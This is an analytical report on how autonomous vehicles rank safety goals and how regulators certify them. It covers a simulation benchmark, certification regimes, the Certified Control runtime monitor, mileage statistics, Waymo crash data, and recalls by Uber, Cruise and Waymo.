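The benchmark has 200 common scenes, half of them with a pedestrian, and 27 near-accidents. The common scenes were selected from several thousand combinations of manoeuvres so that every combination closely resembles a selected one. For the near-accidents, a language model turned collision reports published by California's motor vehicle department into simulation programs, and people made minor corrections. Each scene leaves details such as speeds open. A search program ran every scene 30 times, using earlier results to look for values that would make the car break more important rules.

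Chang and colleagues tested two simple drivers, one that steered along a given path by fixed rules and a neural network that had learned to drive by trial and error. The error value in the table is 0 if a run breaks none of the ranked rules and 1 if it breaks them all. Breaking a higher-ranked rule raises the value more.

| Scenes | Runs that broke a rule: fixed / learned | Average error: fixed / learned |
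|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% / 96.9% | 0.127 / 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% / 97.7% | 0.124 / 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% / 96.5% | 0.470 / 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% / 92.7% | 0.265 / 0.105 |

The learned driver did worse than the other driver in common traffic, but its average error in near-accidents was at most about half as large. It also broke every applicable rule at least once. The percentages count drifting from the centre of the lane as a violation, and the search program looked for situations that would cause violations, so they are not crash rates. They also don't describe commercial robotaxis, which are far more capable than either test driver. They do show that this kind of benchmark can find many failures.

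### Drivers that hold no ranking

An engineer can read in a rulebook planner that avoiding collisions ranks above comfort. A learned driving policy, such as the neural network in that test, usually contains no such list, so an observer can only infer its priorities from its behaviour. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and interpret this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. One manoeuvre is weak evidence for a ranking, because the same car might have driven through the puddle if there had been oncoming traffic.

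A ranking can still shape a policy during training if it is used to define the reward that the network learns to maximise. Veer and colleagues used their reward for planning, but its smooth version would also suit training. However, training maximises the average reward, and a formula that preserves the ranking when outcomes are certain may not preserve it when rewards are averaged over uncertain outcomes.

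Without the small term for margins, their three-goal reward gives 8.12 points to a policy that never collides but always breaks both lower goals. A policy that meets both lower goals but collides in half of all runs averages 6.05 + 4.06 = 10.11 points, so training would favour it. It would still score higher with collisions in up to 74% of runs. Raising $a$ from 2.01 to a million lowers that limit to about one in a million. The choice of $a$, which was meant to enforce the ranking, therefore sets how much collision risk is accepted in exchange for meeting the lower goals, as a risk threshold does explicitly.

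Testing is a more secure use for a ranking because it requires no access to the network. In one of the benchmark's scenes, the test car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left across its path. In one run, the test car hits the other car and also breaks two rules about keeping clear. In another, it avoids the crash by leaving the road, which breaks three rules about where to drive. The two runs have the same number of violations, but the ranking places the second well ahead.

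Such a score still doesn't test the guarantee of priority, because it doesn't show whether the car had a better option. A tester could look for one by running a ranked planner on the same scene. If the planner finds a better option, the learned driver failed its top goal unnecessarily, but the tester still wouldn't know whether it had traded safety for progress or just driven badly.

A ranking can also intervene on the road, by choosing among several trajectories that a network proposes.

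### What the simulator takes for granted

The simulator gave the ranked planners a list of objects, so none of them had to tell a person in a dark coat from a bin bag. The simulated cars also followed simple equations of motion in which the tyres never slip, so a plan that avoids a collision in the simulator may lead to one on a wet road.

Predictions of other people's behaviour are harder to check. Halder and colleagues assumed that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. A child standing at the kerb is therefore predicted to stay there, and the collision goal doesn't make the planner slow down until the child steps out. In the merging test, the program set 10% of rear drivers and 30% of front drivers never to respond to the merging car. A different mix could lead to a different best plan.

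More computing time does not correct any of these assumptions. It helps find rare failures inside the simulated world, but slowly. A system that fails in one run out of ten has a 4% chance of completing 30 random runs of a scene without a failure. To rule out a fatal error rate of one in a million runs with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three million runs without a fatal error.

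## What certification can and cannot guarantee

Before a driving system carries the public, somebody has to decide that the proofs, simulations and test drives are good enough. In Europe a public authority decides before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States the manufacturer largely decides for itself, and the federal regulator steps in afterwards.

### Who attests to what

Under European type approval, a national authority approves a vehicle type, and the manufacturer may then build and sell vehicles that match it. For driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to document the design and its own tests, and to declare the system free of unreasonable safety risks. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it, audits the manufacturer's safety management, runs selected traffic scenarios, and spot-checks that the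 manufacturer built what the documents describe. If the authority is satisfied, it accepts the remaining risk, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life. The scheme allows only 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. In March 2026 the European Commission began to lift that cap, starting with cars that park themselves.

Germany also has a national procedure. The manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the conditions of section 1e, the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit, and an authority under state law approves the area where the vehicle may drive.

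American federal law has no approval step, so manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not a driving system's choices. NHTSA can investigate later and order a recall. States add their own conditions. California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and Texas requires the written statements described earlier.

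In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. The safety principles meant to guide those decisions were still in draft in summer 2026.

The new UN rules consist of a regulation for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals, and a global technical regulation that self-certifying countries can write into their own law. Both cover systems from Level 3 up (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026) and share the competent-driver benchmark described earlier. The type-approval regulation was not in force in early December 2026, because the objection period in the United Nations notice runs until the end of January 2027.

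According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the American delegate said in January that her country would publish the global version of the rules for public comment. The Chinese delegate described a national regulation based on the same draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities receiving an approval from abroad. The British delegate answered that they would apply only to authorities granting one, so a country may have to accept a driving system that its own officials could not have assessed.

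| Regime | Who attests | Who decides before use | What it requires about the ordering of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | Manufacturer | National approval authority | Life first |
| German national law | Manufacturer | Federal authority, then an authority under state law | Life first |
| US federal law | Manufacturer | No public body | Nothing |
| California and Texas | Manufacturer | State motor vehicle department | No ranking of harms |
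| British act | Company seeking authorisation | Transport secretary | No ranking of harms in the draft principles |
| UN regulation | Manufacturer | Authority granting the approval | Overall safety |

To be approved in the EU or Germany, an autonomous vehicle must prioritize human life, but the EU procedure does little to check that it does. The manufacturer's information form has entries for the system's architecture, safety concept and logic, but none for a list of ranked goals. No scenario in the minimum set of tests makes the vehicle choose between injuring a person and damaging property.

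An authority could add a test of whether the car gives human life "the highest priority", because this is a performance requirement and the regulation lets the authority test any of those. It could hide a dummy pedestrian until the car is fifteen metres away, then repeat the run with empty scrap cars along the kerb and see whether the car steers into them to avoid the dummy.

The regulation requires the system to store when an emergency manoeuvre began, the reason where appropriate, the position and the software version, but not the manoeuvres that the planner rejected. After a crash, investigators would need those to determine whether the planner ranked protecting life above its other goals.

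The "competent and careful driver" has no fixed definition either. Under a proposed amendment to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, and authorities would not presume any one approach to be better. Authorities could approve two systems that meet different standards, such as one modelled on a driver who slows down for every parked van that could hide a child and another modelled on a driver who does not.

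### Safety cases, standards and scenario tests

The UN rules rest mainly on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service. Manufacturers must also keep reporting on performance after launch, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

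Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, compare a safety case to the case for a new skyscraper. Nobody can test many copies of the building, so confidence in it comes from structural calculations. They concede that a safety case lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing, since its strength depends on the quality of the argument and how far it convinces experts. One unjustified step in the argument can also undermine the whole case.

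Three voluntary standards shape what developers put into the argument. Suppose again that a pedestrian steps out fifteen metres ahead. If the car hits them because a camera lost power, the failure falls under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Developers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and whether people can control it, and the standard requires more rigorous development for worse ratings. If the camera worked but the software mistook the pedestrian for a bin bag, nothing malfunctioned, and the case falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of a system that is working as designed.

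Now suppose the system recognised the person and kept straight to avoid hitting a parked van. If the developers specified that choice, the software worked as specified. An assessor could call this a flawed specification under ISO 21448, but the standard provides no ranking of goals to judge it against. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, lists topics that a safety case must address and provides for independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for driving performance and does not rank goals. A developer can therefore follow all three standards without stating a priority ordering, unless an assessor insists on one.

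Scenario tests are more definite. The EU regulation requires a vehicle driving at up to 60 km/h in town or on rural roads to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at no more than 15 km/h. The narrow conditions make this guarantee of outcome testable.

The 2026 amendment goes further for automated parking. At speeds up to 30 km/h, the car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or lie in its path. With the reaction time and brakes used earlier, a car needs 8.5 m to stop from 30 km/h, 1.9 m from 10 km/h and 0.8 m from 5 km/h. If a child steps out from between parked cars one metre ahead, only the car travelling at 5 km/h stops in time. The manufacturer sets the maximum speed to suit the site, so it can meet the requirement by limiting the car to walking pace or by keeping people out of the car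 park, neither of which would work on a city street.

### Certifying reactions, rules and principles separately

Fisher and colleagues proposed a way to organise the evidence by dividing an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers:

- **Reactions** are the system's reflexes, such as adjusting the brakes or holding the car in its lane.
- **Rules** govern normal situations, as the highway code does.
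- **Principles**, often ranked, govern situations that no rule anticipated or in which a rule should give way.

When the pedestrian steps out, the reactions layer controls the braking force. The rules layer prohibits entering the oncoming lane. The principles layer, where the priority ordering of goals belongs, determines whether the car enters that lane anyway, or hits a parked car, to save the pedestrian's life.

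Fisher and colleagues considered existing techniques and regulations sufficient for verifying a car's reactions and rules. The principles layer, which contains the ranking of goals, had the least evidence behind it. They knew of no proposal for applying software testing to it, and formal verification had been applied only to small examples such as the unmanned aircraft described earlier.

Their view of the lower layers is optimistic if the car recognises people with a neural network. Jackson and colleagues consider perception more complicated and error-prone than control, and point out that nobody has a clear specification to verify it against. Developers use machine learning to recognise pedestrians because they cannot write down what a pedestrian looks like.

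Fisher and colleagues start from how authorities license people to work out what a certifier should check. Simulation can assess physical skills. Knowledge has to be assessed in scenarios, because software could store the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them. For ethical priorities, the certifier verifies the reasoning if the software represents it explicitly, and otherwise observes the software's behaviour in scenarios designed to pose a conflict.

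The certifier also has to check things that a driving examiner can assume. An examiner doesn't need to ask whether a learner knows that a child matters more than a van, because the examiner can rely on the learner's common sense, which software lacks.

Fisher and colleagues want regulators to state which rules matter more, how bad each outcome is and when breaking a rule is acceptable. They note that, when they wrote, drivers in Germany could not exceed the speed limit even to save a life, because speeding might endanger someone else. If that still applies, a system that speeds to avoid an accident breaks the law there, however well it has verified its reasons.

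They also ask for a minimum level of activity, since an air traffic control system could otherwise keep aircraft apart by grounding them all.

### A small program that checks a large one

A manufacturer can also build in a runtime monitor that can overrule the car's main software, as in Hasuo's design for RSS distances. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary and to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a monitor with its own perception cannot meet all three requirements. In falling snow, for example, a simple monitor either brakes for snowflakes or ignores so many reflections that it misses a motorcycle. A more sophisticated one could tell snowflakes from a motorcycle but would be too complex to verify.

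Certified Control, a design by Jackson and colleagues, relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The main software must send the monitor evidence for every action it proposes. Jackson and colleagues call this evidence a certificate, but it is unrelated to a regulator's approval.

To drive straight on, the software selects lidar points that show a clear path. A reflection from a given point means that the laser beam met nothing on the way there. The monitor then checks three properties:

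1. Every point is at least a stopping distance away.
2. The points span the whole cross-section of the lane.
3. The gaps between them are too small for an obstacle above a set size to fit through unnoticed.

The software may leave out points that come from snowflakes. If it also leaves out the points on a real obstacle, the monitor blocks the action because of the gap they leave. In the full design, the sensor signs its readings, so the software cannot invent points to fill the gap.

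The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti when there was enough space ahead. When the researchers altered the main software to overlook plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor stopped the car. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software and libraries that prepared the evidence. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code met its specification, and used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument for up to about 100 points.

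A second monitor checked lane markings. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system, it caught several lane-detection errors, which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. But it also rejected lanes whose markings were faded or hidden by other cars. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for production, and the researchers had not yet formally verified this monitor.

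A handful of trials on a model car cannot establish a failure rate in traffic, but a 32-line monitor is short enough for any manufacturer to verify, and it can stay the same when the rest of the software changes. By comparison, Jackson and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines whose verification took 25 to 30 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof.

The lidar monitor provides only a modest guarantee. It can miss a tall, thin object and cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock. It also checks the road at a single moment, so a pedestrian may step out from behind a van just after it has approved the path.

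The priority of life would be harder to monitor in this way. A few sensor readings can support the claim that one path is clear, but showing that every path would hurt someone, and that the chosen one would hurt least, requires evidence about all available paths. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fail when checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding one. Wongpiromsarn's search method produces a proven limit on how much better any other plan could be, but a monitor would have to trust or repeat the simulations behind that limit.

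### How many miles without a death?

Counting deaths avoids all questions about how the system works. As in the earlier calculation, a fleet whose fatalities occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile covers $n$ miles without one with probability $e^{-\lambda n}$. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely, which leaves

$$\lambda \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

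American roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. An autonomous fleet would have to drive about 238 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A single death would lengthen the test by more than half. The test also gets longer as human drivers become safer, and NHTSA's early estimates for later periods are below the 2023 rate.

| US death rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
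|---|---|---|
| 1.26 (2023) | 238 million | 377 million |
| 1.20 (2024) | 250 million | 395 million |
| 1.06 (first half of 2025) | 283 million | 448 million |

Jackson and colleagues cite 275 million miles, from a calculation that used an older rate of 1.09.

The test also fails many good systems. A fleet twice as safe as the 2023 average has only a 22% chance of completing 238 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

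The EU's indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours is even harder to demonstrate, because doing so would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. If the 1,500 vehicles of a type that may be registered in a year shared those hours equally, each would have to drive nonstop for 20,000 hours, or more than two years. The limit is meant for market introduction, so an authority has to accept other evidence that a system meets it.

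Software updates make the problem worse because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. On this strict view, the mile count restarts at zero after each update, so a company that updates every month would need to drive 238 million miles a month. That would take about 57,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year.

A new version usually shares most of its code with the old one, so ignoring the earlier miles would waste evidence. But a company that wants to count those miles needs to argue that the update did not increase the risk. It can replay recorded drives and past near-misses with the new version, or show that the update did not change a verified monitor. The mileage then becomes part of a safety case, and its value as evidence depends on how the system works.

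The same formula applies to tests on a track. If a car protects life ahead of its other goals in all 300 runs of one scenario, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in that scenario is at most 1%. This is useful evidence about the car's priorities, and much cheaper to get than driving 238 million miles, but it covers only that scenario.

### Adding up the ways to fail

A certifier can combine a proof with test results. Suppose somebody has proved that the vehicle never breaks the top goal as long as its perception is right, the proof's assumptions are true and the program works as specified. If the vehicle does break the goal, at least one of these conditions must have failed. Over any given period, therefore,

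$$\Pr(\text{top goal broken}) \le \Pr(\text{wrong perception}) + \Pr(\text{false assumption}) + \Pr(\text{program error})$$

The bound holds even if the conditions do not fail independently. If fog blinds the sensors and makes other drivers behave unexpectedly in the same hour, the sum counts that hour twice, which makes the bound more conservative.

If, hypothetically, the chance of failure per hour were six in 10 million from perception, three in 10 million from assumptions and one in 10 million from the program, the total would be one in a million. A perfect proof of the program would lower that total by 10%, while halving perception errors would lower it by 30%. The program's share must also include cases where the planner fails to find a better path, which a proof about the choice between plans does not cover.

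Engineers still have to measure the other terms. By the rule above, they need five million hours without a relevant error to support the figure for perception. They can collect some of this evidence faster than data on road deaths by running the perception software on recordings in which people have labelled every pedestrian.

The bound can also be true but too loose to be useful. If other drivers break the assumed limits once in a hundred hours, the middle term alone is about 1%. Most of those breaches harm nobody, so a tighter bound multiplies their frequency by the chance that a breach leads the vehicle to break the top goal. That chance has to be estimated from simulation or road records.

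The bound can be much lower for a guarantee of priority than for a guarantee of outcome, because a pedestrian who steps out within the vehicle's stopping distance violates only the assumptions behind the guarantee of outcome.

### What a certificate is worth

A certificate can support a guarantee of outcome only where low speeds or restricted access remove most of the ways to fail, as in a car park. On public roads, it can support at most a guarantee of priority, meaning that the decision program follows its ranking of goals given what the car perceives and the options its planner finds. This guarantee requires an explicit ranking, a proof that the program follows it, and scenario tests of the complete vehicle. None of the regimes in the table requires such a proof. If a learned driver has no explicit ranking, certifiers can use only the scenario tests.

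The UN and British rules aim at bounded risk. When a system is new, its certificate rests mainly on argument, because the system hasn't yet driven enough miles to confirm that the risk is bounded. The approval is in effect provisional, which is why the UN rules require monitoring in service. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, took a similar view in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calling the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

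Advocates of formal methods think certification could guarantee more. Fisher and colleagues regard formal methods as the most solid and reliable way to certify autonomous software, because testing can never show that bad behaviour is absent. This argument is especially strong for priorities. A car rarely has to choose between protecting a life and protecting a parked van, so a fleet could drive 238 million miles without a death and still provide almost no evidence of how it would choose.

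Sceptics can argue that if such conflicts are rare, formal certification is worth less, because a proof that the car resolves them correctly prevents few deaths. The money might save more lives if spent on recognising pedestrians in the dark. Jackson and colleagues favour verification but doubt that it is feasible at any cost for systems that make extensive use of machine learning. Their doubt is a good reason not to require a proof of the whole vehicle, but it is a weaker objection to verifying an explicit ranking of goals, since a decision program can be small and EU and German law already require it to put life first.

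## Crash records and recalls of driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the fleet's crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers in the same places. These rates are strong evidence that a driverless fleet can keep risk low, but weak evidence about which goal its cars put first.

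| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than the benchmark predicts, which implies about 3 where average human drivers would have had 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8 expected crashes, so if the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%. Estimates for single cities are less certain. Atlanta had no such crashes where the benchmark predicts 1.9, but a fleet no safer than local drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

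These figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't give a fatality rate. At most three of the crashes were fatal. If even one was, 271 million miles would be too few to show that the fleet matches the 2023 national rate. The count may also be incomplete, because Waymo classifies severity from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

### How fair is the benchmark?

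Waymo derives its benchmark for human drivers from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles per mile. Counting crashes per mile instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark excludes freeways and includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that the cars improve on current traffic, but their advantage over a sober, attentive driver might be smaller.

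Peer reviewers have examined the method but not the latest figures. A 2025 comparison by Waymo researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles. They found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted, but 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 predicted. Waymo counts all of these regardless of fault, including those where another driver hit its car from behind.

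The comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the driverless car, because police data also leave out vehicles that were not touched. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance therefore has no effect on the comparison. Partly for this reason, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough. They cite 74 cases in which San Francisco's fire department reported robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these delays harmed a person, but 11 of the cases were around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. An average would not reveal a shift of risk towards its residents.

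Koopman and Widen also point out that NHTSA has historically identified defects by looking for specific behaviour linked to a pattern of harm, rather than by weighing a vehicle's overall safety. A company may therefore have to recall its software even if its fleet has an excellent average safety record. The recall documents sometimes show which goal the software prioritized.

### What approval the fleets held

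No federal agency had approved any of these fleets' driving systems before use. The NTSB found that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, on 24 October 2023, partly because Cruise had not disclosed that its car dragged a pedestrian. The same department has authorised Waymo's driverless service and its expansion, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025). The first school-bus incidents in Austin happened before Texas required written statements from operators.

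The California permits come closest to certification, but they don't require a ranking of harms, so these records cannot show whether certifying a ranking would have prevented anything.

### Six cases in which goals competed

| Case | Goal that won | Goal that lost | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Avoiding needless emergency manoeuvres | Softening the impact | Perception, then ranking |
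| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Clearing the traffic lane | Staying still after hitting a person | Perception and a missing rule |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Not obstructing priority vehicles | Staying stopped for the bus | Ranking, triggered by new predictions |
| Waymo, school bus, January 2026 | Continuing the trip | Staying stopped for the bus | Wrong answer from a remote worker |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Continuing at lower speed | Staying out of the water | Ranking or a missing rule |
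| Waymo, freeway roadworks, 2026 | Avoiding other hazards, at least in some cases | Staying out of the works | Perception, ranking or both |

The pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving car was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night. Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and lost her previous path, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

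The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid an imminent collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. Its engineers had also added a one-second "action suppression" to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, until about a second before the car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph.

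Braking would probably have made a large difference. If the car was travelling at about 42 mph when the software predicted the collision, the pedestrian was about 22 m ahead. With the half-second response and 8 m/s² braking from the earlier example, the car would have hit her at about 28 mph, with half the energy.

Uber's perception software caused the emergency, but a design choice removed the last chance to reduce the harm. Once the crash was unavoidable, a lower-priority goal took over, as happens with a yes-or-no collision goal. Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. Cruise later had to update its software because its cars braked unexpectedly with other road users close behind. But in this crash, Uber's software had been tracking something in the road for more than four seconds.

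On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but still struck her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software mistook the impact for a side collision. The car was supposed to clear the lane after some collisions and stay put after others.

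The Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). The car could have gone up to 100 feet. It stopped because one wheel was spinning differently from the others, which triggered a fault check, according to the law firm's report quoted by The Autopian.

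The software could have ranked a person's safety above keeping traffic clear and still dragged the pedestrian, because it had misidentified the collision. A proof that the program follows its ranking, given its beliefs, would still have held. Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle should not move after striking a pedestrian until it has established where that person is. Such a rule might have prevented the dragging because it doesn't depend on classifying the impact correctly, although it does require the software to keep track of someone its sensors can no longer detect.

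The clearest recorded fault in how a driverless car ranks its goals involved Waymo's cars and school buses, and it caused no collision. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had also programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that a car waiting for a bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive past it.

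The feature had been in the software for some time before it caused this problem, which began with a release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and the software then more often classified the car as obstructing a bus. A ranking fault can therefore stay hidden until an update to another component creates the conflict. A certifier who had tested the ranking only with the old predictions might have passed it.

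In November, Waymo changed its software so that a car stopped for a school bus "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped. It then recalled 3,067 vehicles. Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it considered the fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

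In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

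At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. To a bystander, the Waymo car's violation would look the same as one caused by the ranking fault, but reordering the goals would not have prevented it.

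On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026). Since the car had detected the water, the fault lay in its response. Either the software had no rule to stop for such water on faster roads, or another goal outranked the rule. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) does not establish which. As an interim remedy, the company kept its cars away from faster roads that might flood. This changes the operational design domain but does not test how the software ranks its goals.

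A third recall concerned cars that drove into freeway roadworks. In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the roadworks, or to both. The remedy improves recognition, changes the priority and makes a car slow down if it detects that it may be in a construction zone. That will help whichever the cause was, but an outsider cannot tell how many of the seven Bay Area cars recognised the cones and drove through anyway.

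NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Cruise marked it "not reported", and Waymo left it blank in all three filings. Readers can therefore learn about the rankings only from each company's own descriptions of the defect and the remedy.

### Inferring a ranking from crash rates

Crash rates combine everything that affects safety, including perception, caution, braking and luck. They could reveal a bad ranking of goals only if conflicts between protecting life and lower goals were common enough to change the overall rate. Cruise estimated that, without its software update, a crash like the one in San Francisco with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). At that rate, a fleet would have about 3 to 27 such crashes over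 Waymo's 271 million miles.

An indefensible ranking of goals could go unnoticed in a fleet with excellent crash statistics. For example, a hypothetical fleet might be identical to Waymo's except that it protects its own bumper whenever that conflicts with protecting a pedestrian. If this conflict arose once in 50 million miles and caused a serious injury each time, it would add about five serious crashes to Waymo's three over 271 million miles. The fleet would still have 86% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, and its expected total of eight would lie inside the confidence interval for Waymo's actual record.

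A car that always puts life first would still have a very high crash rate if it often failed to recognise pedestrians, and changing the order of its goals would not correct this.

Individual crash reports rarely help in judging a driverless car's priorities. Companies must report serious crashes to NHTSA, and The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report from Miami Beach in July 2026. A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo taxi. The public version withholds the street and the exact date, and does not describe what else the taxi could have done. In Dallas the following month, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The case began much like Cruise's,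 but judging the taxi's priorities would require knowing when it detected him and how much room it had.

### Records that would allow a test

An assessor could test priority directly with two kinds of information. One is the ranking itself, published with its violation scores and risk thresholds. The other is a log of each conflict, containing what the software perceived and predicted, the manoeuvres it considered, their scores and any messages to or from remote workers. The assessor could then replay the conflict in three steps:

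1. Rank the recorded options using the software's own perceptions. If a better option was available, the car did not follow its ranking.
2. Search for better manoeuvres that the planner never generated.
3. Correct the perceptions from the video and rank the options again. If the best option changes, perception contributed to the failure.

If the published ranking put human injury above unnecessary braking, Uber's car would fail the first step. Cruise's car might pass the first step but fail the third. Waymo's car would fail the first step at the earliest known occurrence of the 2025 school-bus fault, on 22 September, weeks before the company's engineers had traced the cause.

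Companies already do part of this privately. Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations for similar situations, and concluded that its updated software would have stayed still on 2 October. NHTSA can demand records too, and its investigation of the Santa Monica collision covers how Waymo intended its cars to behave near schools. But Bot Mutiny reports that the totals in NHTSA's school-bus investigation are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often the cars failed.

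The log would have to include conflicts that ended without a crash, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise a company could submit only the conflicts its cars had handled well. Serious conflicts would still be scarce. If one occurred every 50 million miles, it would take 15 billion miles to collect the 300 needed to bound the failure rate at 1%. An assessor would therefore have to add milder conflicts and simulated variants, such as the same street with the pedestrian five metres closer. A replay becomes less reliable once the car departs from its recorded path, because the other road users in the recording cannot react.

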